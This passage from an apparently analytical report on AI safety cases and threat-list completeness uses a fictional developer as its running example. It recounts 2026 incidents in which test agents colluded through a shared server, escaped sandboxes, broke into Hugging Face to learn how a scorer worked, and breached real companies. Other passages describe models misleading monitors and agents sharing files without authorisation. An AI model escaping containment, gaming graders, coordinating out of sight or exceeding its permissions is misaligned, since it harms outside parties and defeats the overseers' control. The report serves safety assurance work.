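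A reviewer also needs to be able to publish. Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's 2026 reviews, and METR says it wants to move to letting companies remove only sensitive information. Anthropic didn't use the veto on these reviews, and the only redaction led METR to reword one minor issue. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. But when a developer has a veto, the published reviews may not be typical of all the reviews written.

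METR had more freedom in the project described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR also began with its own question, whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It therefore didn't start from a company's list of pathways, although its question still covers only one broad threat.

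Whoever sets the scope of a review decides which omissions it can find. METR's sabotage reviews covered only sabotage, so they could not show that Anthropic had overlooked a different kind of threat. METR's review of automated research left out the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. A developer could commission an excellent review of every threat on its list and still have nobody looking for threats outside it. At least one reviewer should therefore examine the whole deployment.

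In the running example, 78 threat lists had passed the earlier checks, and eight of them (10%) still had a material omission. Suppose reviewers with a blind first pass, good access and a broad scope found omissions in three of those eight. Then 75 lists would pass, of which five (7%) would be incomplete. If reviewers who started from the developer's list found omissions in only one of the eight, 77 would pass, of which seven (9%) would be incomplete. These rates are guesses, like those for the other checks.

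### What companies have promised and what Illinois will require

Most outside review is still voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of those reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

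In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's June 2026 progress report describes a small precedent. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

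Embedded evaluators should be good at finding omissions that appear when a system changes. If Northmere gave Alder the power to send payments, an embedded evaluator could ask about it the same day, while an outside reviewer might hear about it months later. But after a year of meetings with the safety team, an evaluator may think like the team. Northmere could replace its evaluators regularly and ask each new one to write a threat list in the first week, before anyone explains which threats the company worries about.

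Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Whether they reveal omitted threats will depend on what the auditors have to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework could pass a developer whose framework is incomplete. A yearly audit could also come too late for a new model, since a developer might release and replace it between audits.

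## Did published lists contain what went wrong in 2026?

After something goes wrong, a developer can check whether it was on the threat lists that existed beforehand. Engineers have done this with chemical plant accidents, and three well-documented failures at OpenAI and Anthropic now make it possible for frontier AI. A published list usually contained the broad category of failure, but a description of how it happened was much harder to find.

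### Fixing the rule before looking

The test asks three questions of each list:

1. Did it contain the category?
2. Did it contain the pathway?
3. Had its authors considered the threat and set it aside?

Almost any incident can be made to fit almost any list, so the matching rule has to be set first. Under a workable rule, someone describes the incident in one sentence before anybody opens the list, covering who acted, in what setting, by what route and against whom. A category match requires an entry whose own definition covers the conduct or the harm. A pathway match also requires the entry to give the actor, the setting and the route. A dismissal counts only if somebody wrote it down before the incident. As with a crosswalk, two people do the matching separately and record any match they disagree on as a matter of judgement.

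Version 4 of the AI Risk Repository came out in December 2025, but the current International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, so the Safety Report can't be tested against anything that happened in January 2026.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In one test, ExploitGym, a model has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each copy of the model, or agent, to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer without internet access. But the agents shared one server, called Artifactory, from which they installed software.

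The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents that were stuck noticed traces of one another in Artifactory and began leaving messages in its folder names. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

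The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, then uploaded a dataset designed to make the company's servers reveal their own credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several parts in under 13 hours.

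All this gained the agents nothing. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The incident used for the test happened during a pre-release evaluation. AI agents that should have been isolated worked together, escaped through a shared service and broke into an outside company to improve their scores.

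The repository covers the category fairly well. Its newest subdomain, "multi-agent risks", clearly matches. Readers could disagree about whether "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" does, because the agents were trying to pass a test that people had set them, and that goal could be seen as either theirs or OpenAI's. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" fits the damage, but it belongs to a domain about malicious people.

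None of these headings describes the pathway. One of the 1,725 entries beneath them might, but nobody seems to have published a search of those entries for this incident.

The Safety Report came closest of the published lists to dismissing the threat when it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The attack arguably falls outside the report's strict definition of loss of control, because OpenAI had shut down the main model by 25 July.

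OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity. So OpenAI had listed the category, but the harm came from running ExploitGym, a test it was using to measure that danger.

Fortune (2026) reports that in February, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting misalignment protections that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "high" cyber risk. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not demonstrated. The agents in July reportedly worked independently for days. OpenAI's reason for not applying the protections may have been sound in February, but such a reason no longer holds once a model gains the missing ability. A developer therefore has to check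 it again for every new model, including those it never plans to sell.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's own records contained most of the pathway by July. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access.

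On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They rebuilt it and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board on 8 July.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

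A rule that every near miss becomes an entry on the threat list would have helped more than any catalogue of published risks. The EU Code of Practice comes close, since it tells companies to consider near misses when they identify risks. But somebody has to recognise the near miss first, and a note asking for a missing file, for example, looks harmless to anyone who isn't already worried about agents talking to one another.

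### Anthropic's models break into real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports. In August, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

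All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, attacked it, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

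The nearest category depends on why the models did this, and Anthropic changed its mind about that. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By that explanation, the nearest matches are the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" and the Safety Report's section on reliability.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. That brings the incident closer to the repository's heading "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", though Mythos 5 was still working on the exercise it had been given. The repository's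 headings stayed the same, so the match shifted only because the explanation changed. Anyone who runs this test should record which explanation they used, and redo the match if it changes.

Anthropic's own documents also matched the incidents only partly. The company says it had described milder forms of both behaviours in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. Under a strict test, a system card would count only for breaches that happened after it was published. The company's sabotage reports are a poorer match because they were about misaligned models that contribute to a later catastrophe, whereas the models in these incidents were trying to finish an exercise.

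Yet Anthropic also says its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. In threat-list terms, Anthropic had identified the general category of threat but not the specific pathway that led to the incidents.

The omission persisted despite a company-wide drive to harden Anthropic's defences, which began in April and for which the company moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

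A new entry for "misconfigured sandbox" would still be too narrow. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### The filters that weren't running

The third failure involved no attack. In May 2025, Anthropic began to deploy models with classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for the next eleven months, the filters did not run on the company's 133 million chats with contractors.

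The gap opened in May 2025, so only lists published before then count. The Safety Report of January 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, as did the repository and Anthropic's own policy. Northmere's three-line list also includes them. The lists lacked the pathway, in which a safeguard everybody relied on was switched off for one group of users. A crosswalk would not reveal this omission, but STPA might, because its analysts ask what happens if nobody applies a given control, and they do so for every control.

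| Incident | Nearest published entry | Category | Pathway | Set aside beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | "Multi-agent risks" | Listed | In no heading | Arguably, as beyond current systems |
| Anthropic's breaches | "Lack of capability or robustness" or "AI pursuing its own goals" | Matter of judgement | In no heading | No known dismissal |
| Filters not running | Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | In no heading | No known dismissal |

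None of the three incidents involved an ordinary customer using a released model. Northmere's safety case begins on the day Alder goes on sale, so even a complete threat list for that case could leave out an attack by Alder during testing. Few of the repository's entries concern harm that arises before deployment, so a crosswalk would do little to reveal the gap. Northmere needs either a second safety case for training and testing or an earlier starting point for the current one.

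### What the companies added afterwards

OpenAI's technical report says organisations should "no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction". OpenAI also expects criminals to build groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. That attack therefore added pathways to two categories, misconduct by AI systems and deliberate misuse. Northmere's entry on cyber misuse should now include a criminal who runs hundreds of cooperating copies of Alder.

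OpenAI also extended its attention to risks before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI will revise its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

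OpenAI is drawing up a list of events that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs. If that rule had existed in May, the message board should have triggered it. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It says future incidents may not resemble this one.

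Anthropic mostly added tests, which is consistent with its view that the category was already known. One test is a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Another borrows part of the attack on Hugging Face, so Anthropic is also learning from a competitor's incident. In a replica of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

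Outside testers who use Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards must now commit to certain practices, including verifying that the sandbox is sealed, confirming that the task can be solved, and writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.

Anthropic's August Risk Report is weaker evidence of a change. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, lists this as one of two threat models whose ratings rose. But the Risk Report covers the period to 15 July, and Anthropic began the search that uncovered the breaches on 23 July, so the new rating may have had little to do with them.

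### Using an incident database as a standing check

Northmere can learn from other AI incidents before it has its own. Each month, it can read the new entries in public incident databases and ask whether its system could do the same thing. For each entry, it either adds a threat to its list or writes down why the threat doesn't apply. This takes perhaps a few hours a month, and it's the only check in the series that keeps working after the safety case is signed.

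The entries need some cleaning before anyone counts them, because the same event can appear twice. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries. It recorded the Anthropic breaches in July as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and again in September as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

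An early entry may also give only an early explanation of the incident. The September entry attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A developer who read only that would check its network settings but not consider what its model does when it finds a connection it shouldn't have. So Northmere should revisit an entry when the company involved publishes its investigation. It should also write its own one-sentence pathway for each incident, because a category label such as "cybersecurity" would only lead it back to a category it has already marked as covered.

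Private records are probably more valuable than public ones because they include near misses. METR wants AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. If developers had shared such logs, Northmere could have learned in May instead of August that agents were leaving notes for one another.

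In the running example, 75 threat lists had passed the earlier checks, and five of them still had a material omission. If a year of reading incident reports revealed the omission in one of those five, four of the remaining 74 lists (5%) would still be incomplete. The rate of one in five is a guess, and it assumes that the omitted threat happens to somebody else first.

### Hindsight, silence and rare disasters

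Broad entries look like predictions in hindsight. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" fits the attack on Hugging Face fairly well, but it would equally fit a trading agent that hides its losses or a robot that resists being switched off. Northmere could measure how broad an entry is by inventing ten incidents and counting how many it matches under the same rule. If an entry matches nine of them, its match with a real incident is almost no evidence of foresight.

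One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident". AI risk researchers had known for years that agents might collude or escape. If the details still astonished one of them, the lists can't have been very clear about what developers should expect.

Claims about safeguards have the same problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. A more informative test would be how well they detect an incident their designers haven't seen. The equivalent for threat lists is to write down and date specific pathways in January, then compare them with the year's incidents in December.

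The test also can use only incidents that somebody has found and disclosed. The earliest of the three breaches that Anthropic announced in July had gone undetected for about three months, and the one from January for about seven. US Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which is reassuring only about its own records.

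Incident databases are especially likely to omit cases in which a model misleads its overseers. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. A database built from what monitors catch will contain few such incidents, even if they are common.

Frequent small failures are also little help in judging the risk of rare catastrophes. OpenAI expects incidents like the attack on Hugging Face to become more common, so there should soon be many recorded cases of agents breaking into computers. Decades may pass without an AI-assisted pandemic, but that would not show that the danger is small. If a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. If Northmere deleted biological weapons from its threat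 list, the list would still cover the attack on Hugging Face and the four Anthropic breaches exactly as well as it does now.

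## What may a safety case claim after the checks?

After all these checks, Northmere still has to write a sentence about whether its threat list is complete. It could choose between three versions:

- **Absolute claim:** the list contains every threat.
- **Search claim:** the list contains every threat that these named methods found up to this date.
- **Risk-limit claim:** threats missing from the list add no more than a stated amount of risk.

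### What each wording would need

No check can establish the absolute claim that the list includes every threat. A check that finds no gaps only makes the claim more likely, and one missing threat disproves it. The claim is also stronger than the argument needs, since it would be false even if the only missing threat were harmless. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls a full list of hazards before operation infeasible for AI, because only tests that resemble real use reveal new capabilities and risks. It suggests narrower claims, such as that a system is safe for certain users and tasks, or no more dangerous than a reference system. The developer then updates the case as it discovers and fixes hazards.

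Northmere can prove the search claim almost completely from its own records. A reader can take any threat from the workshop notes and look for it on the list or in a file of rejected threats. But a developer could also satisfy this claim with one careless meeting, and even after a good search, listing every threat found doesn't show that no important threat is missing. Northmere must either add a claim that its methods were good enough, which brings back all the earlier doubt, or narrow its top claim to "Alder poses no unacceptable risk from the listed threats". The narrower claim is honest, but it leaves whoever approves the release to judge the other threats without help from the safety case.

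The risk-limit claim is the most useful for that decision. Anthropic's sketches of safety cases describe the ideal conclusion as a bound on the probability of catastrophe. To support such a bound for unlisted threats, Northmere needs to estimate the chance that the list is missing a material threat and the chance that the missing threat would cause severe harm. The checks give a rough idea of the first chance but almost no evidence about the second.

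Suppose there is a 5% chance that the list omits one material threat. If that threat had a one in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm during the twelve months, it would add a risk of one in 20,000. If it had a one in ten chance of causing the harm, it would add a risk of one in 200. Buhl and colleagues sketched a yearly limit of one in ten million. Even if the listed threats posed no risk, meeting that limit would require the omitted threat to have at most a one in 500,000 chance of causing the harm.

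Other industries set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. These thresholds don't set an acceptable level of harm, so there is no total to divide between listed and unlisted threats.

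Northmere could avoid absolute numbers by claiming that Alder's unlisted threats are no worse than those of its previous model. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with a shifting baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the last, the final one is 2.6 times as risky as the original.

### How doubt about the list limits the total

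Confidence in the top claim can't exceed confidence that the list of threats is complete (see the first section), so 90% confidence in completeness caps it at 90%. With 95% confidence in each of Northmere's three sub-claims, and all four components independent, confidence in the top claim is about 77%. Barrett and colleagues also describe a more cautious method, the "sum of doubts", which subtracts all the doubts from 100%. Northmere's doubts are 10, 5, 5 and 5 percentage points, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75%. This lower bound holds even if the components aren't independent, so without assuming independence, confidence in the top claim is between 75% and 90%.

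A real case has far more components. In the small fragment about detecting a new kind of cyberattack, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in three claims, given their evidence. Multiplying these by the confidence in four side-claims gave 20% overall. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% overall, all seven components would need about 99.3% confidence, and if one were at 95%, the other six would have to be certain.

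### Are these numbers false precision?

Nobody has measured Northmere's 90% confidence in completeness, and multiplying it by other guesses can make it look like a measurement. For example, Barrett and colleagues' panel of language models put the probability of the doubt "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" at 71%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. The 6 points measure how much the answer varied when they ran the panel ten times, not how far 71% might be from the truth.

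The calculated confidence also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Splitting a claim into several pieces, each with its own small doubt, can lower that confidence even though the system hasn't changed.

These are good reasons not to put "77.2%" in a safety case, and Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figures. But the cap holds without precise figures, because anyone who seriously doubts that the list is complete should be at least as doubtful of any conclusion that depends on it being complete.

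Northmere can also use rough numbers to decide what to do next. Suppose confidence in completeness is 80%, which makes the total 69%. A month of better cyber tests might raise confidence in the cyber sub-claim from 95% to 99%, and the total to 71%. A month spent searching for threats would raise the total to 73% if it added only five points to confidence in completeness. The search would still be the better choice if confidence in completeness started at 60% or 90%, so Northmere doesn't need an exact figure. It should publish a range with its reasons, and say whose judgement the range represents.

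### Doubts that nobody can assess

Assurance 2.0 lets a developer keep a residual doubt if the developer assesses how severe and how likely the resulting harm would be, and someone explicitly accepts that risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish doubts about whether the reasoning is logically valid, whether the evidence is good enough, and whether a valid step holds in the setting where people will use the system. Barrett and colleagues propose adding "contextual doubt", about outside events that the developer can't control. Northmere's doubt about its list is partly logical, because the listed threats may not account for all the risk, and partly contextual, because criminals may invent a new use for Alder next spring.

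Barrett and colleagues had trouble assessing a doubt like this. Assurance 2.0 doesn't appear to include a method for this, and their cyber example became circular, as the first section described. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, someone has to estimate the risk from an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues think the same difficulty may arise for other kinds of harm.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes the safety case for the fictional RobotCorp as still too immature to produce confidence figures or residual doubts. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's scheming case in 2026 and found that DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. DeepMind didn't say how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues recommend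 that reviewers estimate the residual risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate, much like a blind first pass for threats.

Barrett and colleagues (2025) mention one possible solution, which is to put more emphasis on resilience. Northmere can't estimate the chance of a threat it hasn't imagined, but it can limit how much damage any single failure of Alder could do.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the list

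The cap applies only if the top claim rests on a single argument that needs every component. Suppose Northmere adds a separate argument that built-in limits would keep harm below the threshold whatever the threat, and reviewers have 80% confidence in it. The argument from the threat list has a 23% chance of failing. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.23 × 0.2, or about 5%, so confidence in the top claim rises to about 95%.

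This arithmetic makes general safeguards look attractive, and OpenAI has proposed relying on them during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

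The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, OpenAI suggests using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandboxes and the systems around them, then closing any gaps. A sealed sandbox should help whether an agent tries to cheat on a test, steal code or do something nobody has predicted.

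The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't help Northmere much once customers have Alder. Containment can also fail. OpenAI later disclosed that on 20 September, about a week before it published the guidelines, a model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited internet access. That is a reason to doubt the 95% above, because the threat list and the safeguards can fail together. If nobody at Northmere thinks of a route out of a sandbox, it will be missing from the list and nobody will have blocked it.

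Some safeguards can cause harm. An off switch would stop Alder from breaking into another company, but if ambulance dispatchers can no longer work without Alder, switching it off could cause the deaths that Northmere wants to prevent. For these customers, Northmere would do better to send updates to a few sites at a time, keep the previous version ready and make sure the dispatchers practise working by hand. These measures would limit the damage from many kinds of failure, including some that Northmere hasn't thought of.

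Northmere has to make such choices early. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one of many steps. They criticise AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished model behaves well in tests.

### A margin for unlisted threats

Northmere could also reserve part of its acceptable risk for threats it has missed. Suppose it decides that the total chance of severe harm from Alder over twelve months must stay below one in 10,000. It could limit the listed threats to half of that, or one in 20,000, and reserve the other half. The reserve would exactly cover a 5% chance that Northmere has missed a threat with a one in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm. If the missed threat had a one in ten chance instead, the reserve would be 100 times too small.

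So a margin is only as good as the reason for its size. To support its figure, Northmere could check what share of last year's serious incidents followed pathways missing from its list. If three out of ten did, a 5% margin would be hard to defend. But this count would mostly reflect frequent, smaller failures, so it couldn't justify a margin for rare catastrophes.

If Northmere uses capability thresholds instead of probabilities, it can still leave a margin by acting sooner. For example, it could require its strictest safeguards when Alder completes half the steps of a cyberattack instead of all of them. This gives some protection against mistakes in the tests but less against an omitted threat, which may not involve cyber skills at all.

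### Monitoring with a promise to act

Monitoring is more useful if the developer has already promised what it will do when an alarm goes off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a promise. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

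The important change in the new rule is that work no longer continues by default when nobody is sure whether an alert is serious. In June, staff saw agents using a software server as a message board and advised that there was no need to stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took hours to spread through its systems, so a pause within an hour could have prevented much of the damage.

A pause also has to work quickly. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the computing infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

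But timing starts only when a monitor detects something. OpenAI's monitors look for a short but broad list of threats: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. If thousands of engineers relied on the same wrong calculation from Alder, such a monitor would probably detect nothing unusual. Northmere would also need to look for signs of the harm itself, for instance customer reports and unexplained failures in services that use Alder.

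### Dates and events that reopen the list

Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that people maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. For a threat list, this means setting a date for the next search and naming events that would prompt an earlier one.

OpenAI already has rules of this kind for some of its documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is a long time between reviews for AI agents. If the length of tasks they can complete doubles every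 89 days, as METR estimated, it will grow about fourfold in that time.

Events can show that a threat list is out of date well before the next scheduled search. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

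Northmere can learn from other companies' failures only after those companies disclose them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI gave a group of agents a task to complete using only local files. When the agents struggled to share files, one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI disclosed this in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. If other developers had known in April, they could have added "agents find an unauthorised way to share files" to their threat lists before the attack.

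For Alder, Northmere might reopen the list when:

- it gives Alder a new tool, permission or major update;
- customers start using Alder in a new critical service;
- Northmere or another company reports a serious incident or near miss;
- a reason for rejecting a threat no longer holds;
- six months have passed since the last search.

Northmere also needs a rule for what happens next, or staff may put off the review while customers keep using the new feature. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Northmere could likewise keep a new payment tool switched off until someone repeats the relevant part of the threat search. After an incident elsewhere, it could give itself two weeks to decide whether Alder could do the same thing.

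### The record a reader should be able to inspect

A claim about a search is worth little if nobody can check how the developer searched. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register record the scope and assumptions, the methods used to identify risks, and each version's changes. For a completeness claim, Northmere needs more detail:

| Part of the record | What Northmere writes down |
|---|---|
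| Scope | Alder's version, tools and customers, the twelve-month period and the definition of severe harm |
| Sources compared | Each catalogue, official list and incident database, with its version and the date of the comparison |
| People asked | Their expertise, their ties to Northmere, and whether they saw the list before writing their own |
| Questions asked | Every workshop and panel question, including those that produced no new threat |
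| Threats rejected | The reason, who decided, any objections, and what change would make the reason invalid |
| Changes to the list | Each new or reworded threat, when it was added and which check found it |
| Last search | A separate date for each method, and the date or event that will trigger the next |
| Remaining doubt | The estimated range, the reasons for it and the name of the person who accepted it |

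The rejected threats deserve the closest attention. Suppose Northmere rejects a threat because Alder can't make payments. If it records that reason instead of just "low risk", an engineer who later adds a payment tool can search the file and find every decision that the tool affects.

Northmere should also make it hard to alter the record after an accident. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, and Northmere could use it to keep dated copies of the threat list and the reviewers' first drafts. Some entries will describe dangerous pathways in too much detail to publish. Northmere can show those to its reviewers and a regulator, and publish a version that states how many entries it withheld and why.

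With this record in place, Northmere could combine a search claim with a frank estimate of what it may have missed:

> By 1 October 2026, we had searched for threats using the methods in Appendix A. Our list contains every threat we found except those in Appendix B, which explains why we rejected them. We think there is a 5% to 20% chance that the list omits a material threat. To limit the damage from an omitted threat, we release updates in stages and test manual backups. We will search again by 1 April 2027, or sooner if any event in Appendix C occurs.

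A reviewer could check almost all of this against the record and challenge the reasons behind the estimate. Northmere's board would still have to decide whether a 5% to 20% chance of a material omission is acceptable in a product that dispatches ambulances.
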